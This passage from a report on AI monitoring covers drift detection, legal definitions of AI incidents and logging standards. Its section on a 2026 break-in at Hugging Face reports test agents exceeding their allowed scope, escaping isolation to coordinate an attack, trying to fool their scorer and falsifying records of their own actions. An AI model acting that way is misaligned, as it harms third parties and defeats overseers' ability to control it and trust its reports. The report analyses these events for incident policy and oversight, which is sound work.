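The two kinds of change can also hide each other. If the shares move to 35%, 25%, 22% and 18% while accuracy on illness claims falls from 85% to 80%, overall accuracy is 89.95%, almost exactly what it was. Lewis's rule classifies the inputs as stable, so neither measure shows that people who claim for illness are getting less accurate decisions.

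Bayram and colleagues divide most drift detectors into two families that match this distinction. Distribution-based detectors compare the inputs and don't need correct answers, but they can raise alarms about harmless changes. Performance-based detectors track errors, so they react only when performance suffers, but they need someone to supply correct answers quickly.

A well-known performance-based detector, the Drift Detection Method, records the lowest error rate so far and its standard deviation. It warns when the current error rate is roughly two standard deviations above the minimum, and declares drift at three. If the insurer's system had decided 1,000 claims with a steady error rate of 10% and then began to get 20% wrong, the method would declare drift after about 240 more claims. Researchers call this detecting concept drift, but the method uses only errors, so it would also declare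 drift if the supplier had released a worse model while the claims and the rules stayed the same.

### A proposal for statistically valid tests

Dolin and colleagues want to replace the occasional manual checks they describe in medical AI, a field in which few products have a surveillance plan at all. They propose formal tests that keep a change in the data separate from a fall in performance. By "statistically valid" they mean methods with explicit guarantees on error rates, stated assumptions and reproducible results. Their procedure has four main steps:

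1. Compare the inputs from before and after release. This needs no correct answers, and a significant difference indicates data drift.
2. Test for label shift. If there is none, compare the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. Standard tests cannot compare P(y | x) directly, so the researchers infer concept drift from a change in the joint distribution when the inputs have not changed.
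3. If the data has changed, test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ chosen in advance. With M₀ as performance before release and M₁ as performance after it, the test looks for evidence that M₀ − M₁ > τ. Another version checks whether M₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum.
4. Mark each prediction as right or wrong and test whether the errors now occur in different kinds of cases. Then search for the subgroup, above a minimum size, whose performance has fallen most.

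The procedure resolves most of the insurer's problems. Suppose the insurer sets τ at three percentage points. When the shares change and accuracy rises to 90.9%, the first step detects data drift in the large samples and the third finds no degradation, so the insurer has no reason to retrain the model. When errors increase on illness claims but better results on other claims offset them, the third step finds no degradation, but the fourth can detect the increase.

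It can do so only if the insurer has enough labelled claims, meaning claims whose correct answers are known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 80% with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the insurer would need about 900 labelled illness claims from each period. For the fall to 45%, about 20 from each would be enough. A monitoring team can therefore confirm a large failure with few labelled claims, once it looks at the right ones, but may not be able to get enough to confirm a small failure.

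The order of the steps is also a risk, because an insurer might save money by comparing only the inputs and not paying for correct answers until there is an alarm. It would then never discover the fall to 45%, because the inputs did not change. The procedure avoids this only if the organisation also pays for correct answers regularly to test for concept drift.

Dolin and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the cost. Hospitals can use stand-ins for the correct answer, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They can also concentrate labelling on the cases that would be most informative. The researchers acknowledge that stand-ins can be inaccurate and become less reliable over time, so they need monitoring too.

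They also argue that the main alternatives are weaker. Systems that keep learning from new data need frequent labels and are hard to audit because the model keeps changing. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened but not which patients it affected. Conformal methods, which track how uncertain a model's predictions are, do not distinguish data drift from concept drift. These criticisms are fair, but hypothesis tests also need labels for the most important steps, and the researchers list label scarcity among their open problems.

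The proposal has other limits. The test for covariate shift assumes that P(y | x) has not changed, which a hospital usually cannot verify without a separate test. The tests also become less able to detect changes as the number of input variables grows, and they assume that cases within each period are independent. If a hospital runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control this risk.

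The proposal's most important limit is that it covers only predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, and excludes language models. In its formulas, the data may change after release but the model stays the same.

### Drift in language models

A company that builds on a language model often cannot assume that the model stays the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the usual meaning of concept drift with the changes that occur around such a model. Users may write different prompts, but the model, the documents it searches, its tools or its refusal policy may change too. The paper treats monitoring as change-point detection, where the aim is to raise an alarm soon after a change without too many false alarms.

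*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) defines "model drift" as a shift in a language model's outputs when the deploying team can see no update to its weights. The definition includes unannounced updates by the supplier, changes in users' inputs and the decline in quality that comes with very long prompts. It depends partly on what the deployer knows, so an update would count as drift only for companies that the supplier had not told about it.

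**Inputs without fixed features.** The PSI needs data sorted into groups, and free text has no predefined groups. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) instead converted prompts into numerical representations and compared them. On one measure, where lower scores mean a greater difference, prompts differed more between regions (an average of 0.05) than between time periods (0.54). They also trained 81 small models on about 4.7 million real prompts to find out whether such differences affect performance.

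They report a "73% average loss" under shift, meaning that a model lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons with a rival trained on prompts like those in the test. Another language model, GPT-4o, chose the winners. The figure does not mean that performance fell by 73%, since an equally good model would lose half its comparisons if there were no ties. The result is good evidence that training on the right users' prompts helps small models, but it does not measure how much a deployed model deteriorates.

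Privacy can make comparing prompts even harder. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that works only on structured descriptions of queries, which include some information about user satisfaction, for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Such a method can detect only the changes that its descriptions capture, much as the insurer's PSI depends on its four groups.

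**Updates by the supplier.** In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to detect that a supplier's model has changed. They send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average several responses from each of two periods and measure the difference between the averages. They then shuffle the responses between the periods repeatedly to see how large a difference chance would produce. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

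The team checked 189 services from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Only 23% of the services on a large marketplace disclose the probabilities that the method needs. More importantly, the method does not identify the cause of a change or show whether the answers became worse, so an alarm, like a high PSI, is a reason to run other tests.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a changed model. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic change in the distribution of responses, including one caused by new hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines a change as a difference in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. By that definition, neither new hardware nor a new system prompt (the supplier's standing instructions to the model) is a change, although the paper lists system prompts among the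 modifications that deployed models undergo.

**Outputs that vary.** Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a monitor must know how much variation is normal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation first. When it finds no change, it states how large a change it could have missed, which the usual report of "no drift detected" leaves out. The researchers created drift of known strength by training two models on medical advice and varying the harmful share from none to all. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single overall score would have missed the shift because it was concentrated in particular traits, just as the insurer's overall accuracy hid the decline in illness claims.

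**Late or missing correct answers.** An insurer can eventually establish whether a claim was valid, but a request for advice or a summary may have no single correct answer, and checking by hand is slow. Many companies therefore use another language model to score the outputs, but the scoring model can change too. Suppose it rejects 5% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. If true accuracy is 90%, measured accuracy is 87.5%. If true accuracy then falls to 80% in the same week that an update makes the scoring model accept 50% of wrong outputs, measured accuracy is 86%, so it has dropped by only 1.5 points while true accuracy has dropped by 10.

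*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from a separate scoring model, so that the monitor does not rely on that model alone. When the researchers simulated a decline by starting to send a small model questions it could not answer, the combined method raised the alarm significantly sooner on average. More accurate scoring models gave tighter estimates. The test is encouraging, but real declines may be slower and harder to recognise than the simulated one.

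*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. Evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from industry publications and vendors' claims.

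## What counts as an AI incident

When monitoring reveals a failure, someone has to decide whether it counts as an incident. In some places, classifying it as one starts a deadline for reporting it to the authorities. The decision can also affect whether the event is recorded in the public databases that researchers use to study AI failures. Since 2024, international bodies, legislators and US agencies have each defined "incident" or a similar term. Their definitions differ on whether anyone must be harmed, how severe the harm must be, and whether it matters that an AI system acted without instructions.

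### The definitions in use

The broadest definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases its classification on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Most of these focus on actual harm, potential harm or both, so the OECD has a term for each. An "AI incident" is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment. It can also be disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

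The notes that accompany the definitions make them very broad. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation both count as harm to property, and deliberate misuse counts as use. Training a model on proprietary data can be an incident before anyone outside the company has used the model. The definitions also set no minimum severity, so, read literally, they would count an incident every time the airline assistant from the earlier example wrongly refused a refund. Perset and Aranda keep a separate term, "serious AI incident", for deaths and other serious harm, and call it an "AI disaster" if it disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

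Hazards in this scheme include near misses. A design flaw that nobody has yet triggered can also be a hazard, because the definition covers a "circumstance" as well as an event. The definition sets no threshold for "plausibly", so two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a given flaw is a hazard.

The definitions are not binding. OECD's *Name it to tame it* presents them as a common reference point for regulators, who can still choose which incidents and hazards their own rules cover. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items of information for describing an incident. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses it. The framework standardises how an event is described, but national law determines whether it must be reported.

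The EU's AI Act does create such a duty, for a narrower class of events. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, a "serious incident" is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. A "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure also qualifies, as does a breach of EU laws meant to protect fundamental rights. Perset and Aranda aligned their "serious AI incident" with an earlier draft of this definition, but the two definitions now differ. The OECD requires a violation of rights to be serious, while the Act does not. On the wording alone, a single unlawfully discriminatory loan refusal could be a serious incident under the Act but only an ordinary incident under the OECD's definition.

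"Indirectly" is the hardest word to apply. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, it covers harm that follows when a person acts on a system's wrong output, such as a doctor who relies on a faulty analysis of a scan. Article 73 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models sets similar limits for the companies that sign it, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention.

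The EU AI Act mostly does not cover events inside a laboratory. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions.

In the United States, California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. *SB 53* lists four kinds:

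- access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) without permission, or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

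Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define catastrophic risk identically, as roughly the risk that a single event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They argue that this threshold is far too high for a duty as light as reporting, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm that the government would hear about anyway.

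California's reporting duty is light. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the provision, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The last item implies that events inside a company can count. Developers have 15 days from discovery to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents in California, and developers can submit their reports confidentially, according to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

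Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, took a different approach in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026). It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "SI" stands for super intelligence, but here it means AI. The actions can occur during development, evaluation or use, and they need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the organisation.

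An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and those actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. A "near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment might cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident.

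The ten key practices include notifying the government, but all of them are voluntary. They apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

| Definition | Harm required | Whether instructions matter | Events before release | Who must report, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | Actual harm of any severity | No | Included | Nobody |
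| AI hazard (OECD) | Plausible harm | No | Included | Nobody |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Actual harm, usually serious, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No | Excluded, except tests in real-world conditions | Developers of high-risk systems, normally within 15 days |
| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Death, injury or catastrophe; or deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Only for deception, which does not count if an evaluation was designed to elicit it | Included | Frontier developers, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
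| SI control incident (US agencies) | None | Yes: the actions must be uninstructed | Included | Nobody; notification is voluntary |
| SI control near-miss (US agencies) | None, but a risk of a control incident | Yes, because the risk must be of uninstructed actions | Included | Nobody; notification is voluntary |

The OECD's and the agencies' definitions can each include events that the other leaves out. The airline assistant that wrongly refuses a refund causes an AI incident under the OECD's definition because the passenger loses money. It has probably not caused a control incident, because it has not acted outside its task or escaped supervision. An agent that disables its own monitoring and does nothing else causes a control incident, but the event is a hazard at most under the OECD's scheme because it causes no harm.

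A few researchers would drop the list of harms. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, explaining why it is safe to release. It defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, and would give the developer at most 24 hours to notify a government agency. This ties the definition to evidence about risk, which seems to be what regulators most want from reports. However, a developer that makes few claims in its case would have few incidents to report, unless somebody checks that the case is complete.

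### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 shows how much the definition of an incident matters. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, an independent evaluator, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

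About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, although early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers.

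Two of METR's findings matter for the definitions. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but METR could not rule out larger ones.

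Most of the evidence about the harm comes from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but had not finished checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It rebuilt compromised machines, hired outside specialists and told the police. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise.

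Under the OECD's definitions, the break-in at Hugging Face is clearly an AI incident, because the company had to pay for the clean-up and financial loss counts as harm to property. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also classifies it as one. The monitor's entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), cites "direct harm to property and organizational assets", but an AI system wrote that classification and, according to the site, its contents are not the OECD's official views. It is unclear whether the break-in was also a *serious* AI incident, because Perset and Aranda leave seriousness to each jurisdiction and nobody has published a full account of the losses.

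Under the AI Act, the event was probably not a reportable serious incident, though no authority appears to have ruled on it. The Act's exclusion for testing before release seems to cover the research model that ran most of the agents, but it may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market. The Act does apply to "real-world" testing, but it defines a plan for such testing with objectives and a duration, so its drafters presumably had planned trials in mind. One could still argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents got out. Even then, the harm would have to be serious, and the 15-day reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems. The code of practice fits the event better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

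Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena go through that provision's conditions, one of which is that the deception took place "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's exclusion is narrower. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nothing suggests that it meant to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.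 Arnold and Llerena therefore consider this condition arguably met, which seems the better reading.

They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report, published on 26 August, 16 days after Snow's statement, supplied much of the missing evidence. The falsified records make deception far easier to argue. But in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. Since the scorer and the records belonged to OpenAI, tricking the scorer and falsifying the records is arguably deception "against the frontier developer", but the law does not settle whether it is.

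The condition that the event show "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. *SB 53* lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe might come about, and the agents did both. But Arnold and Llerena see a large gap between limited losses at one company and the mass harm the law describes. Snow's conclusion is defensible for this reason, though the law's text also allows others. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the state assembly, considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents were reportable. In December she introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require companies to disclose losses of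 control. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena make a criticism that applies beyond California. A developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or indicates a greater risk, until somebody has investigated it. A law that requires a report only when these things are known therefore depends on information the report was supposed to provide. They would prefer to require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposes a security failure. The break-in would meet all three criteria.

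The event fits every part of the agencies' definition of an "SI control incident". This is unsurprising, because the agencies published the definition three months later, when such break-ins were a widespread concern. The agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them, which compromised a security measure, and they did so during an evaluation, which the definition covers. The attack was also uninstructed, although METR notes that agents received requests and assignments from other agents and may have taken them for instructions. Those other agents were neither the operator nor, on a natural reading, an "adversarial source".

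The table gives the results. "Inference" means the answer comes from comparing the wording with the known facts, not from a regulator or a published legal analysis.

| Definition | Does the break-in meet it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | Yes | Automated label in the OECD monitor; inference |
| Serious AI incident (OECD) | Unclear: the extent of the harm is not known | Inference |
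| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Probably not | Inference |
| Critical safety incident (California) | No, according to the state; the text leaves room for doubt | Snow's statement; Arnold and Llerena; inference |
| Critical safety incident (New York, Illinois) | The same doubt, since the wording is identical | Arnold and Llerena |
| SI control incident (US agencies) | Yes | Inference |
| Incident in the 2025 national security proposal | Yes, if the developer had claimed that it could contain its agents | Inference |

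Small changes to the facts would reverse some of these answers. If a criminal gang had directed the same agents to carry out the same attack, Hugging Face would have suffered the same losses, so the event would still be an AI incident under the OECD's definition. The agencies' definition would no longer apply, because the agents would have been following instructions. If the agents had only exchanged messages, the event would be a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definition, and it would not meet California's definition. The agencies' definition would probably still apply, because the agents had defeated the measure meant to keep them apart.

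The last case is close to what happened. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. A company that followed the agencies' practices would have had reason to treat those events as control incidents, or at least as near-misses, and to investigate them, but none of the laws with a reporting duty would have required it to report them to anyone.

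### How databases select and count events

Public databases have their own rules for what to include. The AI Incident Database accepts events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Near misses are therefore incidents in this database but hazards in the OECD's terms. Editors give each event a number and attach news reports to it. The entry for the Hugging Face break-in includes articles from the Guardian, Reuters and Wired.

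Some of these articles describe further victims. Reuters reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of another technology company, Modal Labs, and Wired reported break-ins at several third-party accounts and services. The database groups these reports under the same number. An editor could just as correctly have counted victims and recorded several incidents, or counted disobedient agents and recorded about 700.

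The OECD's monitor also starts from news reports, but it uses software to find articles, group those that appear to describe the same event, and label each group as an incident or a hazard. The monitor can therefore cover far more news than human editors could read, but its labels depend on what journalists knew at the time. The entry for the break-in dates from 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, and attributes the attack to an unnamed "autonomous AI agent". It also leaves open whether the cause was a "malfunction or misuse", which determines whether the event is a control incident under the agencies' definition.

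The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by type of risk and severity of harm. Adding the two totals would therefore count the same events twice. Adding the OECD's total as well would count many of them a third time, because all three depend on much of the same news coverage. The sum would also mix incidents, near misses and hazards.

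Even a single database's total depends on what it treats as one event. Suppose the airline assistant makes 1,000 refund decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong, and half of the mistakes are wrongful refusals. That is 25 wrongful refusals a day, or about 9,000 a year. The OECD's definition covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", so an analyst could record 9,000 incidents or one. The databases would probably record one if a newspaper ran a story about the assistant, and none otherwise.

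Nobody can read the totals in AI incident databases as rates, because a rate needs a denominator, such as the number of decisions that AI systems made, and the databases have none. The numerator is also unreliable, because it depends on how much journalists cover AI. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen in each of two years. The press covers 10% of them in the first year and, because public interest has grown, 20% in the second, so a database records 100 events and then 200. If people used AI three times as much in the second year, the number of harmful events per use fell by two thirds while the recorded total doubled.

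Coverage is uneven across companies too. When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment. KQED noted that this did not mean other developers had had no such events, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. A company that investigates and publishes its own failures will look worse in a database than one that does neither. Rao and colleagues found that a lack of shared information about incidents, partly due to firms' reluctance to report, affects every category of monitoring in their survey.

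The figures for past months can also change. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed event in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. A June count of May 2026 incidents would have missed it. A recent fall in a database's monthly total may therefore mean only that reporters have not yet found the latest events.

Official reports could eventually provide better figures, because a legal duty to report applies whether or not a journalist is interested. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and distinguish it from the ongoing sharing of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. Little information from these formal notifications reaches the public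 databases. Developers' reports to California are confidential, so the state could learn of an incident that never appears in a database. The Hugging Face break-in appeared in a database but was not reported to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California still has to decide how to sort incident information, and argues that the state must ensure it receives enough of it.

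All of these systems would miss some harms because those harms are not distinct events. Suppose a lender's AI system should refuse 10% of applicants from a certain group but, because of a bias, refuses 12%. Out of 10,000 applicants, it refuses 1,200 instead of 1,000. Nobody can tell which 200 of the 1,200 were refused because of the bias, and each refusal looks normal by itself. The OECD's wording can cover such a case because it includes a "circumstance", and Perset and Aranda expect that small incidents can add up to a serious one. But someone has to notice the bias before it can be reported. None of the applicants could show a newspaper that bias caused their refusal, and the lender will find it only if it compares refusal rates between groups and knows what they should be.

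## What monitoring systems record: logs, traces and identifiers

A lender can compare refusal rates between groups only if its system has recorded every decision. Most of the checks described so far depend on such records, but companies do not all record the same things or give them the same names. Engineers call the data that a running system sends out about its own operation "telemetry". Standards bodies and software projects are drafting rules for AI telemetry, but the drafts differ on what an event is and when to count an error.

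### One request and its record

Suppose the airline's refund assistant is an agent. A passenger writes that a flight was cancelled and asks for a refund. The agent sends the message to a language model, which returns a request for the passenger's bookings. The agent calls a tool that searches the booking system, but the search times out. The agent tries again, gets two bookings and passes them to the model. The model picks one, the agent issues the refund through another tool, and the model writes a reply. Seven minutes later the passenger gives the conversation one star because the agent refunded the wrong flight.

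The table shows a shortened, invented record of this request. Most of its field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies software and naming rules for telemetry, and "semantic conventions" is its term for standard field names and values.

| Record | Parent | Start | Selected fields |
|---|---|---|---|
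| 1. `invoke_agent Refunds` | None | 14:02:10 | `gen_ai.conversation.id`: conv_81; `gen_ai.agent.version`: 2026-11-03 |
| 2. `chat model-a` | 1 | 14:02:10 | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 1240 |
| 3. `execute_tool find_bookings` | 1 | 14:02:12 | `error.type`: timeout |
| 4. `execute_tool find_bookings` | 1 | 14:02:17 | No error |
| 5. `chat model-a` | 1 | 14:02:18 | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 1410 |
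| 6. `execute_tool issue_refund` | 1 | 14:02:20 | No error |
| 7. `chat model-a` | 1 | 14:02:21 | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: stop |
| 8. `passenger_rating` | Linked to 1 | 14:09:40 | `airline.rating`: 1 |

Each of the first seven rows is a span, which OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines as "a single unit of work or operation". Together they form a trace, the linked record of everything the system did to answer one request. The first span covers the whole request, and the others cover steps within it. The eighth row is a log record, a timestamped entry that can exist without a trace. The rating arrived after the trace had ended, so the airline needs the trace identifier in the log record to connect the two.

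Even the basic terms are unsettled. OpenTelemetry's *Glossary* acknowledges that "log" can mean either a single entry or a collection of entries. OpenTelemetry defines an "event" as a log record with a name and a known structure. In a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an event is a change in something's state or circumstances, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The draft also counts an expected change that does not occur. If the airline approves a refund and the money never arrives, that is an event under the European definition, but it is an OpenTelemetry event only if someone has written code to detect the missing payment. A blog post by OpenTelemetry (2026) similarly notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting.

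The record shows that the first search timed out, the second worked, and the refund went through without a technical fault. It does not show why the model picked the wrong flight, because it leaves out the messages. The conventions have a field for these, `gen_ai.input.messages`, but companies must opt in to it because messages often contain personal data. An airline that had opted in might find that the tool listed the older booking first and the model picked the first one listed.

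### What common field names make possible

Common field names let a company combine records from several suppliers without translating them first. Suppose the airline sends 6,000 requests a week to one model and 4,000 to another. The first fails on 300 (5%) and the second on 400 (10%), so 7% of all requests fail. But the second supplier's software stores errors in a field called `err_code` instead of `error.type`. A dashboard that counts `error.type` across all requests will show 300 failures in 10,000, or 3%, which is lower than the true rate for either model. Nothing on the dashboard will indicate that data is missing.

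Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared more than a dozen tools that produce or process this kind of data and found many such mismatches. Two of the tools replace the standard names with their own. Another uses the right names but sends every value as text, so a dashboard has to convert "42" into a number before it can add up tokens. A fourth writes `gemini` where the convention is `gcp.gemini`, which would make Google's models appear twice in a table sorted by supplier. Groves warns that mismatched names produce zeros in dashboards with no error message. Groves works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and calls the ranking of the tools personal. The specific faults are easier to trust than the ranking because anyone can check them in the data the tools send.

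### One run, several failure rates

Two companies can use the same field names and still get different failure rates, because the names don't specify what to count. Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests, each needing one booking search. The first search times out for 120 of them. The agent retries each of these once, and 100 of the retries succeed and 20 time out again. Of the 980 requests that go ahead, 50 end in a wrong decision, and none of those 50 involved a timeout.

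| What counts as a failure | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt at a search that timed out | 140 | 1,120 attempts | 12.5% |
| A search that failed even after a retry | 20 | 1,000 searches | 2.0% |
| A request that did not get a correct decision | 70 | 1,000 requests | 7.0% |
| A request with any timeout or wrong decision | 170 | 1,000 requests | 17.0% |

The first two rates are both compatible with OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors*, which recommends that software not record an error on an operation if a retry resolved it and the operation completed. If the agent's code makes the second attempt, as in the record above, each attempt is an operation with its own span, and the rate is 12.5%. If the software that connects to the booking system retries by itself, there may be one span for the whole search, and the rate is 2.0%. An airline comparing two suppliers on this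 measure might choose one only because of where each had put its retries.

The guidance also leaves room for judgement about what counts as an error. A "not found" code from a web server is an error if the application expected the item to exist, but not if it was only checking whether the item existed. One airline's system could therefore record a passenger's mistyped booking reference as an error while another's does not.

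The last two rates in the table depend on a different definition of "error", taken from the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. The draft, which appears in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines an error as a discrepancy between an actual value or condition and "the true, specified or theoretically correct value or condition". By this definition the 50 wrong decisions are errors, even though every operation finished normally. The airline can't identify them from logs alone, so it still needs staff to check a sample.

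Different definitions of "task" and "retry" cause similar differences. Suppose the 20 passengers whose searches failed all ask again the next day and get correct decisions. A log that counts the second requests as new tasks records 20 failed tasks out of 1,020, while one that counts them as retries records none out of 1,000.

Each of these rates is correct. Engineers who maintain the booking system need the first, while a passenger cares about the third. But readers can compare "a failure rate of 2%" with another company's figure only if the report also states the unit, how it treats retries and where the correct answers came from.

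### Article 12 and the main schemas

EU law requires logs but mostly does not specify what they must contain. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technology association VDE, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their operation. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, support the developer's post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system's operation.

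Article 12 sets minimum log content only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A company that sells a credit-scoring system, by contrast, has to work out for itself which events are relevant to the three purposes, or rely on a standard.

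BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for such a standard that draws on a 2022 draft of the Act, envisaged exact log formats, including machine-readable schemas. The two drafts now in progress are looser. The expert behind the proposal had consulted AI auditors, who described problems communicating about how metrics are defined.

**ISO/IEC 24970.** The draft describes what a log entry can include: a time, the component that produced the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a level of severity. It groups the triggers for an entry under three headings:

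- operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks and users' requests
- automated monitoring, such as detection of bias, inputs outside the intended domain, and model drift
- human oversight, such as an operator's intervention

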